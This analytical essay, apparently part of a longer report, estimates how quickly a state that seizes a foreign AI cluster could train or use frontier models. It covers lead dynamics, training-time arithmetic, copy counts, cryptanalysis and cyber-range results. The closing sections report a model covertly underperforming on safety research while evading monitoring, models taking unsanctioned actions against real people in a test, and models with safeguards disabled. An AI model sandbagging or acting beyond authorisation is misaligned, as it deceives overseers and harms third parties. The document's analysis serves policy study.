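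The prospect of a race might also deter states from starting one. In *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2009) argued that the ability to rearm is a source of stability as well as danger, because a state that rushes to rearm knows that others may do the same. Schelling allowed for this too, though in his version the other states might hurry mainly to get a weapon they could use on the first state's facilities. He also raised the possibility of an emergency agreement for all sides to build small deterrent forces under inspection.

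Sagan's argument depends on other states noticing in time, and he wanted monitoring good enough that no state could start rearming unobserved. An open seizure is far easier to notice in time than secret rearmament. But Sagan also pointed out that former nuclear powers would be "more latent" than everyone else, because they would have expertise and operational experience that others lacked. Two states with identical plants might therefore take quite different amounts of time to build weapons, and the slower one would deter less.

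### Bostrom on speed and lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead big enough for "complete world domination", which is roughly what decisive advantage means here. He compared the gap between the leading AI projects with the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before the next project begins its own. If it lasts decades, the others have time to catch up. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible.

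Bostrom nevertheless thought that the leader might win "even if the takeoff is not fast". He expected growth to speed up after a crossover point, beyond which the AI system does most of the work of improving itself. In the model, this would help the leader. Suppose capability doubles every six months before the crossover and every two weeks after it. A seizer with a 14-day head start crosses first, and over the next 14 days its advantage rises from 1.05 times to 2 times. Then the rival crosses as well and the ratio stops rising. The seizer therefore gains a lot from a short delay only if the delay includes the crossover.

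AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI progresses gradually. Many people have doubted this. As the essay describes their view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world. They expect AI to progress more as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, with many competitors growing continuously and acquiring each other's advances through trade and theft. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the original essay, describes this kind of gradual progress as roughly the Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster. He also concedes that one of the essay's key arguments had an important flaw.

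On those figures, a 14-day head start would be worth about five months to four years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. A four-year lead would have been useful to a nineteenth-century army, but it probably wouldn't have let one country rule the others. A six-month head start would be worth 5 to 50 years, and a 50-year lead is much more alarming.

The sceptics' case is weaker for seizure than for ordinary competition, for two reasons. First, the seizer and its rivals would probably stop trading AI technology, leaving theft as the main way to catch up. Second, when progress speeds up, competing companies may also copy each other faster, which would shorten the gaps between them, but governments won't necessarily decide any faster, so the delay before a counter-seizure might not shrink.

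### RAND's model of temporary and lasting leads

Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when an early lead in AI fades and when it compounds. Sytsma models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Once the initial advantage has faded, the equation for quality is

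rate of change of the quality gap = *λ* × quality gap + *β* × gap in effective use

where each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. If *λ* is negative, the follower tends to catch up by copying and by its own research. At −0.14 a year, and with nothing else going on, the gap halves about every five years. If *λ* is positive, better AI helps the leader make still better AI, and the gap feeds on itself.

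A lead can also compound while *λ* is negative. The *β* term stands for what a bloc learns by using its AI. Better AI leads to wider use, and the leader learns from that use how to improve it further. If this loop is strong enough, the leader gains more from it than the follower gains by copying. Sytsma finds a second loop, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses more AI and earns more again. A shortage of chips can then protect the leader instead of holding it back.

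The three growth paths fit this scheme fairly well. Under steady production, the ratio between the two sides falls back towards 1, so the lead fades. Exponential growth is the boundary case, where the ratio stays constant. Under accelerating growth, the ratio rises and the lead compounds.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, in which the leader's initial advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Between 20% and 24% of runs were stable, meaning the lead eventually faded. The length of the advantage had little effect on this share, but it did affect how extreme the other runs became. When investment responded quickly to productivity, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 46% of runs with a 3-month advantage and 62% of runs with a 24-month one.

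These shares are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. The simulations drew *λ* evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, more than 60% of which is positive, so most runs were bound to diverge. The finding that a longer head start changes the severity of the outcome but not its type also follows largely from the equations, because in a system of this kind the coefficients determine whether a gap grows or shrinks, regardless of its initial size. But a real competition might well have a point of no return that only a long head start could reach.

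The model's doubling times are more informative for seizure. Sytsma uses an estimate that recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and that automating AI research might shorten this to one or two months. In the exponential model, a 14-day head start gives a ratio of about 1.2 if the doubling time is two months and 1.4 if it is one month. The speed of AI research in a seized cluster would have to be forecast.

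To get from there to the highest value of *λ*, Sytsma assumed that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a bloc's AI and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by the follower. With *λ* at 0.50 and no contribution from the other loops, a ratio of 1.05 would take about five years to reach 1.9, which is much too slow to defeat a counter-seizure two weeks later. But a seizer that kept its research secret might lose far less to copying. If all software progress counted and none of the speed-up were lost to copying, the same calculation implies that the logarithm of the ratio would double about every two months instead of every 17.

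In Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold income gap is about 10 years when AI is self-reinforcing (*λ* is positive), and the fastest runs take about three. Without self-reinforcement, the median is about 14.5 years. Followers therefore have time to respond, but a response quickly becomes less effective. Sytsma tested a package of policies that slow the leader's research and limit its hardware. When the follower waited until the leader had five times its income, the strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12% of those with it. A weaker policy adopted earlier generally worked better than a stronger one adopted later.

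These results are about income, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would become military dominance. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can rely on it. The model includes no allies or third countries, and no level of capability at which one side can suddenly disable the other. It also mostly sets no limit on the size of a lead, though Sytsma notes that some of the unlimited leads would settle at a large but finite size if followers caught up faster the further behind they were.

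### Why early growth does not identify the path

This arithmetic doesn't show which path AI would follow in a seized cluster, and early measurements might not help much. Exponential growth that doubles every 180 days and the accelerating path that reaches infinity on day 360 both start at 1 and reach 2 on day 180. On day 90 the exponential path is at 1.4 and the accelerating one at 1.3, a small difference given how roughly anyone can measure AI capability. The accelerating path is at 4 by day 270 and about 26 by day 346, while the exponential one is at 2.8 and then 3.8. Governments watching for the first six months would have little evidence that a two-week delay was about to become important.

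The choice of what to measure also matters, because doubling an AI system's effective computing power may not double its usefulness to an army. If each doubling adds the same amount of military usefulness, exponential growth in computing power produces steady growth in usefulness, and a head start is worth about as much as it is with bombs. If most doublings add little but one makes a disabling attack possible, usefulness jumps at a threshold, even though the measured growth in computing power is the same.

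## Measured training times: a seized cluster without a trained model

A cluster with no trained model is the closest AI equivalent of a nuclear plant with no bomb material in store, because the host has the equipment but still has to make the product. On the largest clusters of 2026, the main training run could take as little as a week or two. The host would probably spend longer on the rest of the work, unless it skipped most of it by downloading an existing model.

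### What the seizer still needs

To turn a building full of chips into a model comparable to the best ones, the host needs:

- Electricity. Colossus 2, a cluster in Memphis whose chips belong to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile by a research institute that tracks AI computing. Some of the gas turbines that power it stand across the state line in Mississippi. A host that drew its power from a neighbouring country could lose it.
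- Working chips, with the network and cooling that let them run together. A host that depended on foreign parts and repair would lose some of them over time.
- Data: a very large collection of text and code for the main run, and many practice tasks for the training that follows.
- Training code, which divides the work among the chips and recovers when one of them fails.
- Engineers who have done this before.
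- The main training run, or pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text.
- Further training and testing. Most of the further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

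SpaceXAI's experience suggests how much the other items matter. It has the world's largest cluster by computing capacity, and it planned to release its Grok 5 model in the first quarter of 2026. The model had not appeared by early December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In November Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, which rents chips in the same cluster. Musk's engineers had also spent six to eight months rewriting their software for training and running models. The old software already worked, so a seizer wouldn't necessarily need that long. But a government that has just seized the cluster can't expect to do better quickly if a company with its own chips, staff and code can trail its tenant.

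A developer also uses a lot of computing before the main run starts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and unreleased models. If the final run takes less than half of the research computing, a seizer that had to repeat everything would need more than twice the time of the final run alone. A seizer that knew a working recipe could skip most of the earlier work.

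### The training-time formula

The length of the main run follows from four numbers:

training time = training operations / (chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

Training operations are the additions and multiplications used to train the model. The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from each other.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 116 days on 100,000 chips, if each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and half of that capacity is in use. The cluster would do 5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and finish in 10 million seconds. A million such chips would take about 12 days.

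Real clusters contain different kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less exact than the older 16-bit arithmetic but about twice as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s and can do 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second.

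Published figures for the size of training runs vary by a factor of ten or more. The largest run in a summary by Epoch AI is SpaceXAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, which draws on calculations by the New York Times, gives nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models seem to need much less. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. According to the opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers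 only "most" models.

The table applies the formula to these three sizes of run, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use. The UAE site is the most relevant to seizure because it serves an American company, OpenAI, on foreign soil. Its chips belong to the Emirati firm G42, so the UAE might be able to seize the site by decree. Epoch AI projected the site's capacities. The Chinese figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

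| Cluster | H100 equivalents | 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 14 days | 72 days | 144 days |
| Stargate UAE, December 2026 | 250,000 | 5 days | 23 days | 47 days |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,112,000 | 1 day | 5 days | 11 days |
| Stargate UAE, January 2028 | 2,000,000 | 14 hours | 3 days | 6 days |

These times are probably too short for an inexperienced seizer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also assumes 8-bit arithmetic and use of 50% of the chips' capacity when it estimates training costs, so these assumptions are reasonable for a competent developer. A less practised team might have to use 16-bit arithmetic, which doubles the time, and might use only 30% of the chips' capacity. Together these changes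 would multiply every training time by 3.3. The largest run would then take 35 days on Colossus 2, about five months on the UAE cluster of December 2026, and about 16 months at Horinger.

The formula also shows how quickly conversion times could shrink. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a run of fixed size takes half as long on the largest site as it would have on the largest site seven months earlier. Until now, developers have mostly used the extra capacity to train with more operations. According to Epoch AI, the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is faster than the roughly 3.3-fold yearly growth in the largest site's capacity, so the largest runs haven't become shorter. They may start to if Jared Kaplan of Anthropic is right. 机器之心 reports that he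 thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

### How long real runs take

Companies rarely publish the length of a training run, but Meta gave a fairly full account of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in 2024. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,384 H100s, in 16-bit arithmetic, at around 40% of capacity. The formula gives 68 days. Meta's total of 30.8 million chip-hours works out at 78 days if all the chips ran throughout, so the formula's estimate was about 13% too low.

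Meta also recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, most of them from faulty hardware. It still kept the cluster doing useful work more than 90% of the time, because the software regularly saved its progress and usually restarted without human help. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips of the same quality would stop about every half hour. A team with good recovery software and spare parts could manage this, but a seizer without them might lose much more than 10% of its time. Nobody has published figures for that situation.

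Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 large language models released since 2020. If the trend continues, a typical frontier run at the end of 2026 would last about seven months, with a wide margin of error. Recent runs may well have been shorter, because Anthropic seems to need so few operations to train a model.

Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Methods and chips improve while a run is in progress, and the run can't take full advantage of them. Suppose a company needs its model by a fixed date, and suppose that the efficiency of a run depends on when it starts and grows at a rate *g*. A run of length *L* then yields an amount of effective computing proportional to

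*L* × e^(−*gL*)

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much for the money. This makes *g* about 1.4 a year and the best length 8.6 months. With faster progress the best length would be shorter.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* disputes this reasoning. It finds that two of the model's assumptions are false and that past runs do not support the model's account of how researchers behave. Past runs do fit within all but the shortest of the model's limits, so nine months fairly describes how long developers have been willing to train, whatever their reasons. A seizer would have different reasons. Its supply of chips would be fixed, so it would gain nothing by waiting for better ones, and it would want to finish before other states could respond.

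The gap between runs of several months and the table's times of a few days exists partly because companies use their clusters to try more things as well as to finish sooner. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that a site may not devote all its chips to one run. In April 2026 SpaceXAI was training seven models on Colossus 2 at once, according to 新智元, and its agreements with Anthropic cover about 325,000 chips. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, more than 20 times a month.

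A seizer could cancel the other work and put every chip on one run, but the run would not speed up in proportion. Training steps must happen in order, and beyond some point more chips do little to speed up each step. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where a model may work through a long task piece by piece before training can use the result. The table's shortest times are therefore lower limits on the main run, and they leave out most of the waiting in the later stages.

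A host that seized a cluster like the UAE's could plausibly match an existing frontier model in two to six months if it had its data, code and engineers ready before it sent in troops. This rough estimate allows one to five months for the main training run and at least a month for further training and testing. An unprepared host could easily take a year or more. The preparation is easier to hide than the seizure, since a government can collect data, hire engineers and test its code on a few thousand chips of its own, much as it could build and test the non-nuclear parts of a bomb in advance.

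### Open-weight models as a starting point

A group that seizes a cluster can load an open-weight model on the first day, so it doesn't have to start training from scratch. It could have downloaded the model long before the seizure. Nuclear plants offer no equivalent, because plutonium isn't freely available.

Downloading an open-weight model saves the seizer little computing. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model of January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Colossus 2 could do either computation in little more than an hour, and even Horinger would need less than a day. Newer open-weight models may well have taken more. The download mainly saves the work of collecting the data, writing the code and experimenting to learn how to use them, and a newly seized cluster helps least with that work.

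Open-weight models are not as good as the best closed ones. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up with the United States if American companies paused. This is also a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag, since the strongest are mostly Chinese. In late 2026 the gap still appears to be a matter of months. Comparisons with released models understate the gap, because companies may have better models they have not released. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, its best released model scored 179.4, and an unreleased one scored 186.3 in November 2026, according to 机器之心.

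The seizer could improve an open-weight model without repeating its pretraining. Figures in 机器之心 show how much later training can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but once fully trained they scored 127 and 149 on the same index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than both but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning evidently made up for o3's weaker pretraining.

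This training does need suitable tasks and reliable ways to score them. Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, and Kaplan warns that a flaw in even one can teach a model to pursue its score in unwanted ways. A host that wanted a model for military planning or cyberattacks would have to build or take environments for those purposes. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic released three models with the same pretraining performance, and their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Those eight months are an imperfect guide to how long a seizer would need for a similar gain, because Anthropic was also developing methods that others now know.

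### Matching rivals and overtaking them

If the seizer repeats a known training run, it ends up with roughly the model its rivals already had, and by then they have had time to improve on it. Between August and November 2026, the score of Anthropic's best unreleased model rose from 175.8 to 186.3. A seizer that took those three months to reproduce the August model would have finished 10.5 points behind.

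A state can't gain a decisive advantage by catching up with its rivals, but catching up could still matter if it had no advanced AI before. A country could reach the 1946 threshold without having more bombs than its enemy. Whether matching its rivals' models would be enough to reach that threshold depends on what such models can do for an army.

The seizer could try to overtake its rivals with a larger training run. In six months of uninterrupted use, Colossus 2 could do about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations, or 17 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The UAE cluster of December 2026 could do about four times as many. The formula does not estimate the resulting model's capability, and the record of existing models is discouraging. Grok 4 took at least five times as many operations as most of the Claude models of 2026, yet SpaceXAI trails Anthropic. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability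 to better algorithms, but adds that computing may still be the most important resource for AI research because experiments require so much of it.

The seizure would also take the chips away from their previous users. A company that rented much of its computing from the site would have to slow its research or find other chips, which could narrow the gap between it and the seizer even if the seizer's own training went badly. To move well ahead, the seizer would have to find better methods faster than its rivals, and we can't infer the speed of that research from the time needed to repeat an old training run.

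## Tests and use of current models: a seized cluster that holds trained weights

A host that finds a trained model in the cluster can skip the training run. If it can read the weights and the technicians stay, it could plausibly have the model working on state tasks within a week. That is about as fast as the IAEA thinks a prepared state could turn uranium or plutonium metal into finished bomb parts. But unlike the effects of a bomb, the effect of a sudden supply of AI labour on a war is unknown.

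### From physical control to useful work

Soldiers who seize the building may not get a usable model. While a model is running, its weights are in the memory of the chips, and other copies are in storage. An owner that feared seizure could encrypt the stored copies, keep the keys in another country and shut the machines down remotely. The host country would then have chips and unreadable files, and it would need months to train a comparable model. Companies publish too little about how they protect weights at foreign sites for outsiders to judge how likely this outcome is.

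Readable weights are easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 80 seconds. Loading the weights onto every group of chips in a large cluster takes longer, but it should take hours at most because the machines can pass copies to one another.

The software that runs the model is more of a problem. It splits the model across many chips, processes many users' requests together and keeps track of the work done so far on each request. Most of it is probably on the seized machines, but logins, monitoring and updates may depend on servers in the owner's country. Experienced engineers could perhaps replace those connections in a few days. A team that had to write all the software itself might need months, as SpaceXAI's engineers did.

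Meta lost less than about 19 minutes per interruption on average with Llama 3.1, which gives some idea of how quickly a practised team can get machines working again. A host restarting a whole site after the owner had cut it off would have many problems at once, but with experienced technicians this still looks like a job of hours or a day.

Taking capacity away from customers mostly requires an order. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* mentions his meeting with a programmer whose main tool, the model Fable, was unavailable for this reason. However, the Commerce Department was dealing with a company subject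 to US law, and it only had to stop a service. A foreign host government would also have to start a service, possibly after the company had told its staff not to help.

The host then has to give the model tasks, which is quick if the service already works. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried out a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, 2026. Those four days included a dozen long tests. Connecting a model to military networks and secret data would be slower, because officials would first have to decide what it may see and change.

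The table gives rough estimates for a host that can read the weights. They are judgements based on the evidence above, because no state is known to have seized a working AI cluster.

| Step | Technicians stay | Technicians leave |
|---|---|---|
| Get the weights and software into usable form | Hours to 2 days | 1–4 weeks |
| Restart the service | Hours to 1 day | 1–2 weeks |
| Move capacity from customers to the state | Hours | Hours to days |
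| Get first results on simple tasks | 1–3 days | 1–2 weeks |
| Connect the model to military systems | Weeks to months | Months |

A host with the right people could therefore get useful work from the cluster in two days to a week. A host without them could do so in about three to eight weeks, and could shorten that time by hiring and training its own engineers before the seizure, as it could for a training run.

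The host may already have had access to the same model as a customer before it sent in troops. Seizure would give it far more capacity, hide its use of the model from the owner, and free it from rules the owner enforces through its service, such as vetting people who ask for help with hacking.

### How many copies one cluster could run

A cluster can run many copies of the same model, each doing separate work. A recent software project gives enough detail for a rough count.

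Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside customers.

The 64 copies worked for up to 64 × 11 × 24 = 16,896 hours in total, which gives a price of about $9.80 per copy per hour. Suppose that renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour (an assumption, since rents vary). The price of one copy then equals the rent of 4.9 chips, and

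copies = H100 equivalents / 4.9

| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Copies | Projects like Bun's at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 17,000 | 260 |
| Stargate UAE, December 2026 | 250,000 | 51,000 | 800 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,112,000 | 227,000 | 3,500 |
| Stargate UAE, January 2028 | 2,000,000 | 408,000 | 6,400 |

These figures are probably low, because Anthropic's price has to cover more than chips. A second calculation uses the number of tokens (pieces of words) the copies handled. Sumner's copies read 5.9 billion new tokens and wrote 690 million, or about 108 a second for each copy. A model does roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses. If Fable uses 500 billion weights at a time and the chips run at 10% of their capacity (both guesses), one H100 could support nearly two copies, and Colossus 2 could run about two million.

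That figure is probably too high. It ignores another 72 billion tokens that the copies reread from stored work, which takes up memory and time. It seems reasonable to say that a seizer of Colossus 2 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and a seizer of the UAE site tens of thousands or more. (The Horinger figures also assume that somebody has adapted the model's software to Huawei's chips.)

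A host would struggle to use so many copies well. Sumner ran only 64, and at first they undid each other's changes. One slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process. To run 3,500 such projects at once, a government would need 3,500 well-defined problems and many people able to supervise the work.

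### Software and cryptography

Sumner's project was to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year. The copies took 11 days from the first commit to a version that passed every existing test. They wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute, and two other copies reviewed each line before it was added.

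That speed depended on the tests. Bun already had a suite of more than a million checks, written in a third language, so it worked on the new version unchanged. The copies could therefore check their work without asking anyone. Even so, 19 known faults got through and needed fixing. Anthropic first shipped the new code in one of its own products about five weeks after Sumner merged it. Military software rarely comes with tests this good, and a fault in it may not show until a weapon or network fails in use.

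Cryptography is closer to what a state at war would want. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. The model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. It worked with one researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness.

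The attack cut the work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. It extends well-known tools that nobody had combined in this way. The result is therefore less impressive as a discovery but arguably more worrying, because many other systems may have weaknesses that existing tools could reveal.

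Anthropic also used the model on AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The model improved the best attack on a weakened version, which has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack is still completely impractical. The model produced the idea within a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A seizer would have the same difficulty with any result that it couldn't simply try out. Running a thousand times as many copies would produce more results to check, but the number of people able to check them would stay the same.

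In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced more serious findings. Unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so programmers can't fix them with an ordinary patch. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that American agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat", although the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption.

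*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consulted before the companies' announcement saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but agreed that it posed no immediate threat. These statements are compatible because a real weakness can still take too many resources to exploit.

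Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems to newer encryption but still expect to need until the first half of 2027. If a model found a weakness that was practical to exploit, whoever held the model might have months to use it before a well-prepared target could replace the affected systems. A counter-seizure two weeks later would do little to shorten that time, but it would help the other states find the weakness too and perhaps use it against the seizer.

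### Tests of cyberattack ability

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into and work through without human help. The newest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no route planted by the designers for the model to find. AISI built it with a security firm over five months and had the NCSC review the design.

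| Range | Planted route | Model | Solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

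The results for the two older ranges come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and those for Zero Energy come from Constantin. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the scores do not show what the public can do with them. The scores are a better guide to what a seizer might be able to do if it could get the model to comply to the same extent.

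OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, four months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. On this range, the older model failed every time and the newer one succeeded every time, though AISI thinks the older model might have succeeded with more time or better instructions. A capability threshold would produce this pattern, and it means that the value of a seized cluster may depend less on its size than on which version of a model it holds.

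A single attempt also needs very little computing. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 for 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour, which is close to the price of one copy in Sumner's project. A large cluster would let the seizer try thousands of networks at once, but a few machines are enough for one. If the host has copied the weights to chips elsewhere, denial would remove most of the host's capacity but leave it some of this ability. A thief who stole the weights without seizing anything would have the same ability. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on AISI's cyber tests by less than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured in 2025, though that comparison predates the latest jumps.

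Zero Energy was easier than a real target in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automatic security controls but no security team to watch and respond. The test therefore gave AISI no evidence on whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as though an attacker already had a foothold. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no real users, so it has fewer ways in but less to search. AISI nevertheless regards the scores as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do more with better tools and larger budgets.

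Actual attacks have been less dramatic so far. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) recounts that on November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A week later, the NCSC described the Zero Energy results in much stronger terms in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

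The two assessments probably concern different attackers. The people behind the autumn attacks mostly used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. A state running the newest model without its owner's restrictions would be better equipped, so it could probably do more than they did. The autumn attacks do show that much of the damage from AI-assisted attacks falls on badly protected targets, and every country has plenty of those. Armed forces have presumably protected their most important systems better.

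### Unreleased models

Apart from the December findings in cryptography, all of these results come from models that their developers had released or were about to release. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI also hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were hard to contain or control in internal tests.

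Whether a host could get an unreleased model depends on what the owner does at the site. A company that only serves customers from a foreign cluster has no need to keep its unreleased models there, and good reasons not to. If it uses the cluster for research or training, its strongest weights may be there. A rule against keeping unreleased weights on foreign soil would therefore work like the 1946 consultants' rule against large stocks of bomb material. The company would lose some of the site's value, since it could no longer use the chips there for its most advanced work.

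Even in the worst case, the owner would normally have the same weights at home. The seizer would match one company in model quality and move ahead of every state without access to a comparable model. For those states, the difference between public and internal models could matter more than the size of the cluster.

### Whether a seized model would serve its new holder

Unlike plutonium, a trained model may work better for some owners than for others, because its training affects which tasks it readily does and how well it does them.

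OpenAI published the clearest evidence in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. It gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research, and it did not report that it was doing worse on the safety tasks. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring mostly missed the problem.

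A government that had just seized a model from a foreign company might well give it work that raises stronger doubts. The government would know if the model refused openly, but with no experience of the model, it would have little chance of noticing if the model quietly did the work badly, given that OpenAI's own monitoring mostly failed.

There are good reasons not to rely on this as a safeguard. OpenAI's study covered safety research, and nobody has published a comparable test of military work for an unauthorised holder. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap. The host could also begin with tasks that look the same in any country, such as translation, ordinary programming or planning supplies, and a model may be unable to detect that its owner has changed. Further training could alter the model's behaviour, though this would take time and might damage other abilities.

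Besides reluctance, the host faces the risk that a model will take actions nobody authorised. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test on July 28, 2026, and found that some of the models had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. A seizer in a hurry might create similar conditions with less supervision, and an unplanned attack on a third country could draw that country into the crisis.

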